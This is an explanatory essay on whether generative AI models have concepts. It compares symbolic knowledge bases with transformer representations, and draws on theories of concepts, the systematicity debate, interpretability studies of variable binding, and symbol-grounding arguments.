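# Do Generative Models Represent Concepts? Learned Features Compared with Symbolic Knowledge Bases

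## Concepts, knowledge bases and generative models

A concept is what a person uses to think about a kind of thing, an individual or a property, such as penguins, Paris or length. Someone who thinks that penguins cannot fly uses the concepts of penguins and flying, and can use both again in other thoughts. Since the 1950s computer scientists have tried to give machines something that serves the same purpose, using two very different approaches. In the older approach, people write the concepts down in a symbolic knowledge base, which holds a named symbol for each concept and explicit statements and rules about how the symbols relate. A program then derives conclusions from them. The newer approach is the generative model, a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text, images or video to produce similar material. ChatGPT, Claude and the popular image generators run on such networks.

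Generative models can answer questions about penguins or draw them on request, even though nobody writes a concept of penguins into the models. Philosophers, psychologists and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether anything inside these networks counts as a concept. Some of that disagreement is about the networks, but a good deal of it is about what the word "concept" means.

### What a concept might be

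The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes three main views of what a concept is: a mental representation (something in the thinker that stands for something else), an ability, or an abstract object such as the meaning of a word. Cognitive scientists mostly adopt the first view by default, and then have to explain how such a representation is structured. The concept of a bird is a good test of their explanations because it includes penguins, which are atypical birds.

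The classical view is that a concept is a definition, a set of conditions that every member meets and nothing else does. A bird might be a warm-blooded vertebrate with feathers that lays eggs. The view is appealing because one structure explains how people learn the concept (they put the parts together), how they sort things under it (they check each part) and what it refers to (whatever meets all the conditions). But philosophers have found few such definitions. Edmund Gettier challenged the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief in 1963, and after dozens of attempted repairs philosophers still haven't agreed on a replacement. Psychologists objected that a definition doesn't explain why people sort atypical members of a category more slowly and make more mistakes with them, since a penguin meets the definition of a bird as fully as a robin does.

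Eleanor Rosch, whose experiments established many of these effects, proposed in the 1970s that people categorize things using a prototype, the set of properties that members of a category usually have. Birds typically fly, sing and perch in trees. A penguin does none of these, but it has enough of the other properties, such as feathers, a beak and laying eggs, to count as a bird, though an atypical one. In a closely related theory, people compare new cases with a few remembered examples. Prototype theory explains quick judgments better than careful ones. Even children say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. Prototypes also combine poorly. The typical pet fish is brightly colored, but the typical pet and the typical fish are not.

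People's insistence that the altered dog is still a dog suggests that they reason from a rough biological theory, in which what an animal is depends on hidden causes and not on its looks. On this view, the concept of a bird gets its content from its place among beliefs about eggs, ancestry and flight, much as a scientific term gets its content from the theory around it. The problem is that no two people hold exactly the same beliefs about birds, so it is hard to explain how they could share the concept.

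At the other extreme, Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan held that a concept has no inner structure that fixes its meaning. The concept of a bird, for example, is a bare symbol that refers to birds because of how it is connected with them. This allows someone to have a concept and still be wrong about what it refers to. A man who believes that penguins are fish from the North Pole is thinking about penguins and is wrong about them, which would make no sense if his beliefs determined what his concept referred to.

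Finally, some philosophers, including Michael Dummett and Anthony Kenny, explain concepts as abilities, without positing any inner item. On their view, having the concept of a penguin means being able to do certain things, such as tell penguins from other animals and draw the right conclusions about them. Critics reply that this leaves the abilities unexplained.

Most psychologists now accept that people use prototypes, remembered examples and small theories to sort things and make inferences, relying on different ones on different occasions. The philosopher Edouard Machery concluded from this that there are no concepts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science takes a milder position, distinguishing a concept from a *conception*. The concept of a penguin is a representation that refers to penguins and can occur in many thoughts, and it gives access to a conception, the body of information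 about penguins. That information can vary between people, or within one person from day to day, while the concept stays the same.

Whatever they think a concept is, theorists expect roughly the same work from it:

- It lets its owner recognise the same thing under different descriptions. A penguin is a penguin in a photograph, in a cartoon and in the words "the bird that waddles across the ice". This can fail, as it did for the Babylonian astronomers who had two concepts of Venus and did not know that they were of one planet.
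- It supports inference. Told that the animal in the next enclosure is a penguin, a visitor can conclude that it has feathers and will not fly away.
- It combines with other concepts. Gareth Evans made a strong version of this into a requirement in 1982: someone who can think that penguins swim and that robins sing must also be able to think that penguins sing. (The name for such lawful links between abilities is systematicity.)
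- It serves many tasks. The concept that a person uses to name a penguin is also at hand for remembering one, for arguing about one, or for planning a trip to the zoo.

How many of these attributes a system needs to have a concept is partly a matter of decision. Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, treats "concept" as a theoretical term that one can define narrowly, by the capacity for general-purpose combination alone, or more broadly, to include working memory and control over one's own attention. The narrow definition may admit young children, some animals and some computer systems, but it implies less about what they can do. Shea recommends saying which collection of attributes one means and what it explains. This is good advice because people who define the term differently can agree on every fact about a language model and still disagree about whether it has concepts.

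### The penguin in a knowledge base

One early form of the symbolic approach is the semantic network, a diagram in which the nodes stand for concepts and labelled links between them stand for relations. R. H. Richens built one for a computer at the Cambridge Language Research Unit in 1956, as a go-between for machine translation, and Ross Quillian and others developed the idea in the 1960s as an account of human memory as well. A very small one might hold these statements:

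- Percy is a penguin.
- A penguin is a bird.
- A canary is a bird.
- A bird has wings.
- A bird flies, unless there is information to the contrary.
- A penguin does not fly.

Suppose a user asks whether Percy has wings. The program finds nothing about wings at the node for Percy, so it follows the "is a" link to *penguin*. It finds nothing there either and follows the next link to *bird*, which has the statement that birds have wings. The program answers yes, although nobody wrote down that Percy or penguins have wings. If the user asks whether a canary can fly, the program follows one link to *bird*, finds the default that birds fly, and answers yes. If the user asks whether Percy can fly, the program stops at *penguin* and answers no, because it finds the exception there before it reaches the general rule.

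The program has a rule that a nearer statement overrides a more distant one. The example needs this rule because, in ordinary logic, "all birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" contradict one another as soon as there is a penguin. The rule avoids the contradiction by treating "all birds fly" as a default, which "penguins do not fly" overrides. Given only that Percy is a bird, the program infers that he flies. If the statement that he is a penguin is then added, it withdraws that conclusion. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic, since adding a premise can remove a conclusion. The reasoning is also easy to inspect, because an engineer who deletes the last statement in the list can predict that the program will conclude that Percy flies, and can point to the line responsible.

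Cyc is the most ambitious project of this sort. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to write down common sense, the things encyclopedias leave out because readers already know them. Over the following decades, his staff entered millions of statements by hand in a formal language and divided them into contexts, so that a statement could be true in a vampire novel without being true elsewhere. Less ambitious knowledge bases are widely used. WordNet groups English words into sets of synonyms and links them by relations such as "is a kind of" and "is a part of", and Google has used a large network of entities and facts, its Knowledge Graph, in search since 2012.

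A knowledge base does some of the jobs in the list above well and cannot do others. It is built for inference, and its symbols combine in any way the formal language permits. It also has something like the division between a concept and a conception, with the symbol *penguin* corresponding to the concept and the statements that contain it to the conception. But the six statements are not enough to identify a penguin in a photograph. And if someone replaced the word "penguin" with "G0417" throughout, every derivation would still work. This raises the problem of grounding, which is the question of what connects the symbol to penguins, other than the intentions of the people who typed it.

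### What a generative model holds instead

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes transformers in enough detail to trace how one processes a sentence. The example used here is the unfinished text "Penguins are birds that cannot".

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary has its own embedding, a vector that is often thousands of numbers long, and the network starts with one embedding for each token of the text. At this stage the vector for "birds" is the same in a sentence about penguins as in one about fighter pilots.

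The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer revises them in the light of the context. The main device for this is attention. For the token at position *i*, the network computes a weight *w<sub>ij</sub>* for every token *j* from the start of the text up to *i*. These weights add up to 1 and reflect how relevant each token is. Leaving out some details, the update is

*x<sub>i</sub>* → *x<sub>i</sub>* + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w<sub>ij</sub>* *V* *x<sub>j</sub>*

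where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the vector at position *i* and *V* is a grid of numbers from training. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can take in a large helping of the vector for "class". Several attention heads do this side by side in every layer, each with weights of its own, and a further small network then transforms each vector separately. By the top of the stack, the vector at "cannot" may reflect the penguins, the birds and the negation together. From it the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

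*P*(next token | all the tokens so far)

If the computation has gone well, "fly" gets a high probability. The program chooses a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token.

Training makes the network's probabilities useful. The weights, which are the numbers on the network's connections, start out arbitrary. For each token in the training text, the training program takes the probability *p* that the network gave that token and computes a penalty, −log *p*. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if "fly" got a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it got 0.9. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the penalty. Training on trillions of words produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further on examples of good conversation and on people's rankings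 of its answers.

A network's weights stay fixed after training, whatever the user types. Its *activations* are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, including all the revised vectors, so they differ from sentence to sentence. When researchers claim to have found something like a concept in a language model, they usually mean a pattern in the activations.

A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, learns to remove noise from images. In training, engineers add random noise to captioned images, and the network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and subtracts its estimate in small steps, guided by the user's prompt, until an image is left.

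Neither kind of network has an entry for "penguin". The nearest thing is a language model's embedding row, if "penguin" is a single token in its vocabulary, and that row is for a string of letters. It includes no statement that penguins are birds, and no link that an engineer could delete to make the model treat penguins as able to fly. Developers of a commercial assistant may have connected the network to a search engine or a database, in which case a fact about penguins in its answer may well come from an entry that somebody wrote. The dispute about concepts is about what the network itself does with penguins when it has only its weights and the text it is given.

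### When an internal state represents something

The network may merely look things up. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a big enough table of inputs and outputs could replace representations in any finite task. But a table can't go beyond its entries. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't give the answer to 13 × 12, whereas someone with a representation of numbers and a method for combining them can work it out. Language models are not literally tables. They memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that their capacity for this is limited and that they produce text that is not in their training data. A sceptic can still make the weaker claim that the models only fill in the gaps between memorised examples, and no general description of a transformer refutes that.

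Describing the alternative requires a stricter sense of "representation" than the one common in machine learning. Harding observes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that people in the field use the word for any intermediate state of a network. By that standard every network has representations, so saying that a network has them is uninformative. Philosophers of cognitive science require more. Shea notes that they have no strong consensus on what a representation is, but three requirements recur, and Harding sets them out for language models, as do Millière and Buckner.

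The *information condition* is that the internal state reliably carries information about the thing it is supposed to represent. Smoke carries information about fire: to see the one is to be less uncertain about the other. Yetman uses the standard measure, mutual information, which for an internal state *R* and a feature *z* is

*I*(*R*, *z*) = *H*(*z*) − *H*(*z* | *R*)

Here *H*(*z*) is the uncertainty about *z* before one knows *R*, and *H*(*z* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Suppose half the sentences in a collection are about penguins, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether any given sentence is. A unit in the network that is active for exactly those sentences carries the full bit. If it is wrong for one in ten sentences of each kind, it carries about half a bit, and if it activates at random, it carries none.

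A state can carry information about something without representing it, though. Yetman's street map of Toronto carries information about the city's layout and also about the ink the printer had in stock, but we wouldn't call it a representation of the ink. The *use condition* therefore requires the system's later processing and output to depend on the information in a way that fits the content. A map used only to soak up spilled milk fails this condition. In a network, researchers can test the condition by changing only the state and checking whether the output changes as expected from what the state supposedly represents.

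Millière and Buckner illustrate both conditions with grammatical number. A language model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" has made the verb agree with "keys" despite the singular noun next to it. To test the information condition, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information, but the model might not use it. The researchers therefore remove the information from the activations. If the model then starts to get its verbs wrong, it was relying on what they removed.

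The third requirement, the *capacity for error*, is harder to define, and philosophers often explain it with the example of a frog. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibers in frogs' optic nerves while using magnets to move objects in front of the eye. One group of fibers responded to small dark objects that moved into view but not to straight edges. These fibers did not respond when the researchers waved a color photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog, but they responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph. The researchers were tempted to call them "bug perceivers", as quoted in NYU's *Perception Lecture Notes*. A frog will leap at any small object that moves in the right way, whether or not it is edible.

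Suppose a state in the frog's brain fires at flies and occasionally at a passing bee. Firing at the bee is a mistake only if the state represents flies alone. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "fly or bee" and is right about the bee too. Anything else that triggers it also becomes part of what it represents, so it can never be wrong. A state has to be able to be wrong about flies to represent them; otherwise it is just an effect of its causes, like a footprint. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) finds the same difficulty in Fred Dretske's strict notion of information, on which a state carries the information that there is a fly only if there really is one.

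The usual repair appeals to function. The state represents what it is *supposed* to respond to, which depends on why the state exists. Frogs with this detector left more offspring because it helped them catch flies, so it represents flies, and responding to a bee is a mistake. This repair is incomplete, because one can also argue that natural selection favored a detector of food, or of small dark moving things, and on the last reading responding to the bee is not a mistake. (The fly detector is also a simplification, since later recordings from frogs and toads found no type of retinal cell that responds to prey alone.) In an artificial network, training takes the place of natural selection. Training keeps the weights that lowered the penalty, and a state may exist because it helped to track some feature.

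Yetman would drop the third requirement. Its defenders often argue that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure, but Yetman has two counterexamples. A driver who reads a good map upside down will reliably fail, and a driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about everything else. These examples show that accuracy doesn't guarantee success and error doesn't guarantee failure. They do not show that a representation might be incapable of error, and the second depends on a map that is wrong about most of the city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* puts the distinction between correct and incorrect representation near the center of the subject, and there are good reasons to keep the requirement.

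It does make the experiments harder to interpret. A probe and an intervention can establish that a state carries information and that the model uses it, but establishing what the state is supposed to track also requires a theory of its function. Millière and Buckner describe a further test that can be applied once there is such a theory. Suppose the model produces a plural verb for a singular subject. If the probe decodes "plural" from the activations, and shifting them towards "singular" corrects the verb, then it is reasonable to say that the model misrepresented the subject and that this caused the mistake. If the probe decodes "singular" instead, the mistake has another cause.

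### Representing, having a concept, understanding

A state could meet all three requirements without being a concept. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds *r* and *l*, so something in them sorts the sounds into categories and affects what they do next. Yet most of them have never had a thought about the sound *r*. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts this as a categorical representation without a concept, because hearing the sound does not require a representation that could be used in deliberate thinking. The frog's detector is probably another case, since it steers the tongue but, as far as anyone knows, the frog cannot use it to think anything like "there were more flies yesterday". Showing that a language model *represents* penguins is therefore not enough to show that it *has the concept*. For the second claim, one would also want evidence that the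 model uses the same representation in many tasks and combines it freely with others.

Theories of concepts disagree about where to look for that evidence. Someone who thinks concepts are mental representations will want to look inside the network. A follower of Dummett will consider the network's internals irrelevant and accept only careful tests of what the model can do. A follower of Fodor will ask how the model's internal states are connected to actual penguins, and will care little how good its beliefs about them are.

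Someone can have a concept and understand it only partly. A patient who tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh is mistaken, since arthritis is a disease of the joints. Philosophers commonly hold that he still has the concept of arthritis, because otherwise his mistake would not be about arthritis. But he lacks a proper grasp of what arthritis is. Similarly, a network might have some concept of penguins but understand them only well enough to answer quiz questions, not to help a zookeeper. Yetman argues that language models have representations, but leaves open whether these amount to concepts or give the models any understanding. Researchers have also found that the space in which a language model arranges color words partly matches the way colors look to people. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats this match as evidence about what the model represents, but says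 that it does not imply that the model understands.

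## Arguments from structure: whether concepts need symbols

The symbols in a knowledge base combine freely. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that human thought must work in much the same way, with symbols and with processes that respond to how those symbols are arranged. They were arguing against the connectionists, who modelled the mind with neural networks. Those networks were tiny by today's standards, but the argument does not depend on their size, and the success of language models has revived it.

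### The dilemma

Both sides agreed that thinking involves internal states that represent things, but they disagreed about how those states are organised. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that one can build a symbol-processing machine from network units, much as one can from transistors. But they held that the symbols in such a machine would explain the thinking, and the network would only be the hardware.

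Fodor and Pylyshyn began with productivity, the ability to form an unlimited number of thoughts with a finite brain. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted that this was essential to human thinking, since people struggle with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily follow other sentences with clauses inside clauses, such as one about "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". But an opponent can still refuse to consider more than the finite number of thoughts that anyone actually has, so Fodor and Pylyshyn relied mainly on systematicity, which concerns only short, ordinary thoughts.

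Thought is systematic in that anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry. A phrase book doesn't give a tourist this kind of ability, because he can memorise how to ask for the bill without knowing how to say that it is raining. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected animals to be systematic too. It would be odd to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

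Step by step, the argument is this:

1. Anyone who can think one thought can also think the thoughts that come from rearranging its parts.
2. This is a regular fact about minds, so a theory of thought has to explain it.
3. It follows if thoughts have constituents, such as JERRY, LOVES and PAUL, that mean the same wherever they occur, and if mental processes respond to the arrangement of those constituents.
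4. If a network's states have no constituents, the fact is a mystery. An engineer could build a network with a node for "Jerry loves Paul" and none for "Paul loves Jerry".
5. If a network's states do have constituents, and its processes respond to their arrangement, then it is a symbol system that happens to run on a network.

So a network either fails to explain systematicity or merely implements a symbol system.

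The principle of compositionality requires constituents to keep their meaning across contexts. The idiom "kick the bucket" violates it, so knowing the words "kick" and "bucket" doesn't help a reader understand the idiom. Inference also depends on the principle. We can infer that turtles are slower than Ferraris from the premises that turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" refers to the same relation each time.

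Fodor and Pylyshyn considered getting around step 4 by giving the network features such as Jerry-agent and Paul-patient. If these are basic features, Jerry-agent is no more related to Jerry-patient than to has-a-handle, and a network could have one without the other. The features also fail to distinguish some sentences with two clauses. "Jerry loves Paul and Mary hates Sally" has exactly the same features as "Jerry loves Sally and Mary hates Paul". More specific features, such as one for being the agent of a loving of Paul, would separate the two, but the network would then need roughly as many features as there are sentences. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

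Step 1 is open to question. Shea allows that even people's deliberate thinking may not recombine freely. Its flexibility might instead come from a system of inferences between representations that each combine only in a special-purpose way. But the fact about Jerry and Paul would still need an explanation, and the reply that most influenced later work challenged step 4.

### Binding people to roles with numbers

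Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that connectionists had already made many attempts to put structured representations into networks. Paul Smolensky's tensor product binding is the easiest method to work through by hand.

Let the vector (1, 0) stand for Jerry and (0, 1) for Paul. Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, adding the vectors gives (1, 1) for both "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry", so the sum doesn't distinguish them. Smolensky therefore gave the roles vectors as well. Let (1, 0) stand for the agent, who does the loving, and (0, 1) for the patient, who is loved. To bind a person to a role, the network multiplies each number in the person's vector by each number in the role's vector, which gives a grid called the outer product. Jerry as agent gives a grid with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and Paul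 as patient gives one with the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). The sum of the two grids represents "Jerry loves Paul".

| Sentence | Sum of the word vectors | Top row of the grid | Bottom row of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerry loves Paul | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Paul loves Jerry | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The grids differ, and the network can read the agent back from either of them by multiplying each row by the agent's vector. For "Jerry loves Paul", the top row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. The answer is (1, 0), which is Jerry. For "Paul loves Jerry", the same calculation gives (0, 1), which is Paul. In general, if *f<sub>i</sub>* is the vector for whoever fills role *i* and *r<sub>i</sub>* is the vector for that role, then

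*M* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f<sub>i</sub>* *r<sub>i</sub>*<sup>T</sup>  and  *M r<sub>k</sub>* = *f<sub>k</sub>*

as long as the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

This answers the complaint about Jerry-agent, because the grids for Jerry as agent and Jerry as patient both have Jerry's vector as a factor, and any other person's vector can be bound to either role. A sentence with two clauses needs a second round of binding to give each clause its own role, which makes the representation much larger. If a word takes 1,000 numbers and there are 10 roles, a clause takes 10,000 numbers, and binding clauses to 10 further roles takes 100,000.

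In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that when someone writes "Jerry loves Paul", the word "Jerry" is on the page, whereas no part of a grid made from realistic vectors is Jerry's vector. Each number in the grid mixes contributions from several bindings. A mathematician can calculate Jerry's vector from the grid, but in their view something that is not there cannot cause anything. This seems too strict. If the network itself multiplies the grid by the vector for the agent role and acts on the result, then its behaviour depends on who the agent is, as the use condition requires.

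A harder objection is that tensor products make systematicity possible but not inevitable. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that the systematicity of minds is no accident, but an engineer who can wire a network to accept either Jerry or Paul as the lover can also wire one that accepts only Jerry. A programmer can write a symbolic system with the same restriction, so symbols alone don't guarantee systematicity either.

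### What transformers learn to do

A standard transformer doesn't have Smolensky's roles built in, so if it binds fillers to roles, it has learned to do so. His tensor product is also less necessary in a transformer, which keeps a separate vector for each token and doesn't have to fit a whole sentence into one.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model tags things that belong together, with one tag for Alice and France and another for Bob and Thailand. On this proposal, the activations for a person *e* in pair *k* are roughly

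*f*(*e*) + *b*(*k*)

where the first part depends only on who the person is and the second only on which pair it is. The countries get tags in the same way. The researchers estimated the difference between the tags by averaging over 500 samples, and then exchanged the tags inside LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta. Without any interference, the model's accuracy was 99% to 100%. Exchanging the tags on the countries alone cut it to between 0% and 3%, because the model now paired Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Exchanging the tags on the people alone had the same effect. When the researchers exchanged both, the changes cancelled out and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

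Tags from one task often worked in another. In a version with three pairs, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, accuracy was 88% with the task's own tags, 80% with tags from a task about fruit, 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and only 47% with tags from short biographies. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model from two families, but the model solved one question-answering task by binding in another way.

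*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a study of nine models and ten binding tasks, reports that finding an item by its position works well near the beginning and end of a text but is unreliable in between. This hardly matters with two or three pairs, because such a short list has almost no middle. The models compensate with a lexical mechanism, which finds the answer through the word paired with it, and a reflexive one, which uses a pointer to the answer itself. This combination is much less tidy than a computer's memory, where each variable has one address.

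To study how a mechanism develops during training, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer from scratch on 17-line programs. Each line but the last sets a letter equal to a digit or to another letter, and the model must give the value of the letter on the last line. If a program includes k = 2, j = k and w = j, the model has to follow three steps to find that w is 2, while ignoring the other chains of assignments.

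At first the model got about 12% of the programs right, having learned only that the answer is a digit. Accuracy then jumped to 56% when the model learned to give the digit from the first line or sometimes the second, a shortcut that often works because long chains tend to start there. Much later in training, the model learned to trace the chains, and its accuracy on new programs rose above 99.9%. Wu and colleagues then located the parts of the activations that encode digits and variable names, and swapped only those parts between programs. The output changed as predicted in 92% of cases for digits and 87% for variable names. A single attention head handled both the second and third steps, which is some evidence that the model uses similar representations at each step. But the finished model still mostly used the shortcut when the answer was on the first line.

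In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Llama3-70B, a large model trained on ordinary text, on abstract patterns. They gave it two examples of a pattern and the start of a third, such as "lamp fox lamp, tree cup tree, stone pen". The rule here is ABA, so the answer is "stone"; under an ABB rule, it would be "pen". The researchers chose the words at random so that associations between particular words would not help. The model got 95% of the puzzles right. Gary Marcus and colleagues had used rules like these in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants process symbols.

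The researchers traced its answers to three kinds of attention head that work one after another:

- *Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, compare the third word of each example with the two before it and mark it as an A or a B.
- *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, use those marks to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
- *Retrieval heads*, in the later layers, find the word that has that role in the unfinished example.

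To check that the early heads encode the role rather than just the word, Yang and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that put the same word in different roles, as in "lamp fox lamp" and "fox lamp lamp". Copying the heads' output from one prompt into the other pushed the model towards the answer that the other rule would give. The heads were also necessary. As the researchers switched off the most influential heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Switching off the least influential heads in the same layers had the same effect only when almost all of them were removed. The abstraction was imperfect, though, since the output of the first two kinds of head still carried some information about the particular words.

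Yang's team suspected that the transformer's design might help it learn such mechanisms. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested this by training small networks from scratch on similar puzzles. They measured how often swapping the A and B roles inside a network changed its answer to the one the other rule would give. This almost never happened with 200 training examples and always happened with 100,000. Given enough variety in its data, a plain network without attention reached 100% in all five runs, though how it does so is unknown. Their transformers developed only the first of the three kinds of head, so the result is more about recognising a rule than applying it.

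The researchers also made it possible to succeed without the rule, by using one set of training data in which each word appeared only as an A or only as a B. The networks still got nearly all new puzzles of that sort right, but exchanging the roles almost never flipped their answers, whereas it did so 98% of the time when any word could take either role. Networks trained on this data with a vocabulary of 100 words failed when the researchers reversed which words were As and which were Bs, but networks with larger vocabularies passed.

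This supports both sides. Varied training data can produce something very like symbols in a network that has none built in. But a network trained on less varied data can solve the same puzzles by association, which fits Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that what a network learns depends on the statistics of its training.

### Where the structure gives out

Researchers can test for compositional ability by keeping certain combinations out of the training data. Millière and Buckner report that on such tests, standard transformers are almost perfect when a known word appears in a new position in a familiar structure, but fail almost completely when the structure is new, such as a deeper nesting of phrases like "the cup on the table in the room". Some of this failure comes from quirks in the notation used to represent meanings in the tests, and the models improve significantly when researchers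 remove those quirks.

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tried to train a transformer directly to combine known words in new ways. They gave it a long series of small invented languages rather than one big dataset, and it had to work out the rules of each from a few examples. In such a language, "dax" might mean a red dot and "dax fep" three red dots. Anyone who then learns that "lug" means a blue dot should take "lug fep" to mean three blue dots. On new languages, the model was as accurate as people and made the same kinds of mistakes.

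Critics have since found failures in Lake and Baroni's model that are hard to reconcile with a grasp of the rules. According to Millière and Buckner, the model fails on trivial variations of structures it has learned, its success depends on which label goes with which meaning, and it cannot handle more repetitions than its training included. Someone who understood a rule about repeating could apply it one more time. The model falls short of an ideal symbol system. It comes much closer to what people actually do, which isn't perfectly systematic either, though people would presumably manage the extra repetition.

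Stored knowledge can also interfere with a general rule. In 2025, researchers traced how language models complete syllogisms and found a circuit that works whatever the premises are about, but the models' knowledge of the world could override it. For example, if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, it follows that penguins can fly, but a model that has learned otherwise may give that conclusion a low probability. Psychologists have long known that the subject matter of a problem also affects how well people reason about it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the leftover information about particular words in Llama's heads may explain similar effects in language models.

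### Which horn the evidence favours

Shea's contrast between general-purpose and special-purpose combination helps to sort these results. Applied to the steps of a computation, it separates general steps from content-specific ones. The step from "it is a dog" to "it may bark" is content-specific, because it relies on a link between dogs and barking that is no use for thinking about penguins. The step from "P and Q" to "P" is general, because it works whatever P and Q are about. On the first horn of their dilemma, Fodor and Pylyshyn in effect charge that networks have only content-specific steps.

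The criticism applies to the networks that learned which words were As and which were Bs, but not to the binding tags, the tracing of variables or the heads in Llama, which work for arbitrary names, letters and words, though not perfectly. For those tasks, the first horn of the dilemma fails, and the evidence points to the second.

Defenders of a language of thought, the view that much of thinking uses language-like representations, can readily accept that, since they never denied that a network could run a symbol system. If researchers open up a network that reasons systematically and find variables, values and a way of looking one up from the other, then the old explanation of systematicity was right. Yang and colleagues concede this, saying their results vindicate the claim that some form of symbol processing is necessary. They add that the results count against the claim that it must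 be built into networks from the start.

But the second horn also requires that the network *merely* implement the symbols, so that a psychologist could describe the thinking without mentioning the network. That isn't true of these models, because a description that mentioned only variables and rules would mispredict their answers whenever stored knowledge overrides a syllogism. It would also misdescribe how Wu's model gets many of its right answers, which it takes from the first line without tracing anything. Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed human lapses on limited memory and attention, noting that people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. That defence works for tangled sentences, but not for a shortcut that is part of the model's normal way of answering.

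The language-of-thought account is therefore right about part of what these models do, and the models have at least some of the capacity for free combination that concepts need. But Llama's heads treat "penguin" as an A or a B exactly as they would treat "stone" or a meaningless word.

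## Arguments from meaning: whether text can give a model concepts of things

A system could combine words perfectly without any of them being about anything. Philosophers raised this objection to computer programs that worked with symbols, long before language models existed.

### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him notes in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes back other shapes, and the rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. Searle pointed out that he would still not understand a word of Chinese, although he was doing everything a computer does when it runs a program. His argument depends on the premise that handling symbols by their shapes is never enough for understanding.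 The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the room as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed a narrower problem in 1990. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that is entirely in Chinese. Every word she looks up leads to more words she can't read, and she never reaches the things the words refer to. Harnad's premise is that a symbol can't get its meaning only from other symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Searle was asking about understanding, which he never defined, whereas Harnad asked how a symbol could mean something without a person to interpret it. Harnad was also more hopeful than Searle, because he thought a program's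 symbols could get their meaning if engineers combined the program with a neural network.

Harnad aimed his argument at symbolic programs. Searle began with a program that answered questions about stories, though he thought his argument also applied to neural networks. A knowledge base therefore has the same problem, which its English words make easy to miss. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues were fooling themselves with names. Calling a program's main loop UNDERSTAND does not show that it understands anything. McDermott advised calling it something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understands. The same advice applies to the nodes of a semantic network and to the labels researchers give to features inside a neural network.

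Terry Winograd's 1968 program SHRDLU does not seem to avoid the problem, even though it obeyed instructions such as "Pick up a big red block". The blocks were data in the same computer, and Winograd's own code determined what the word "block" referred to.

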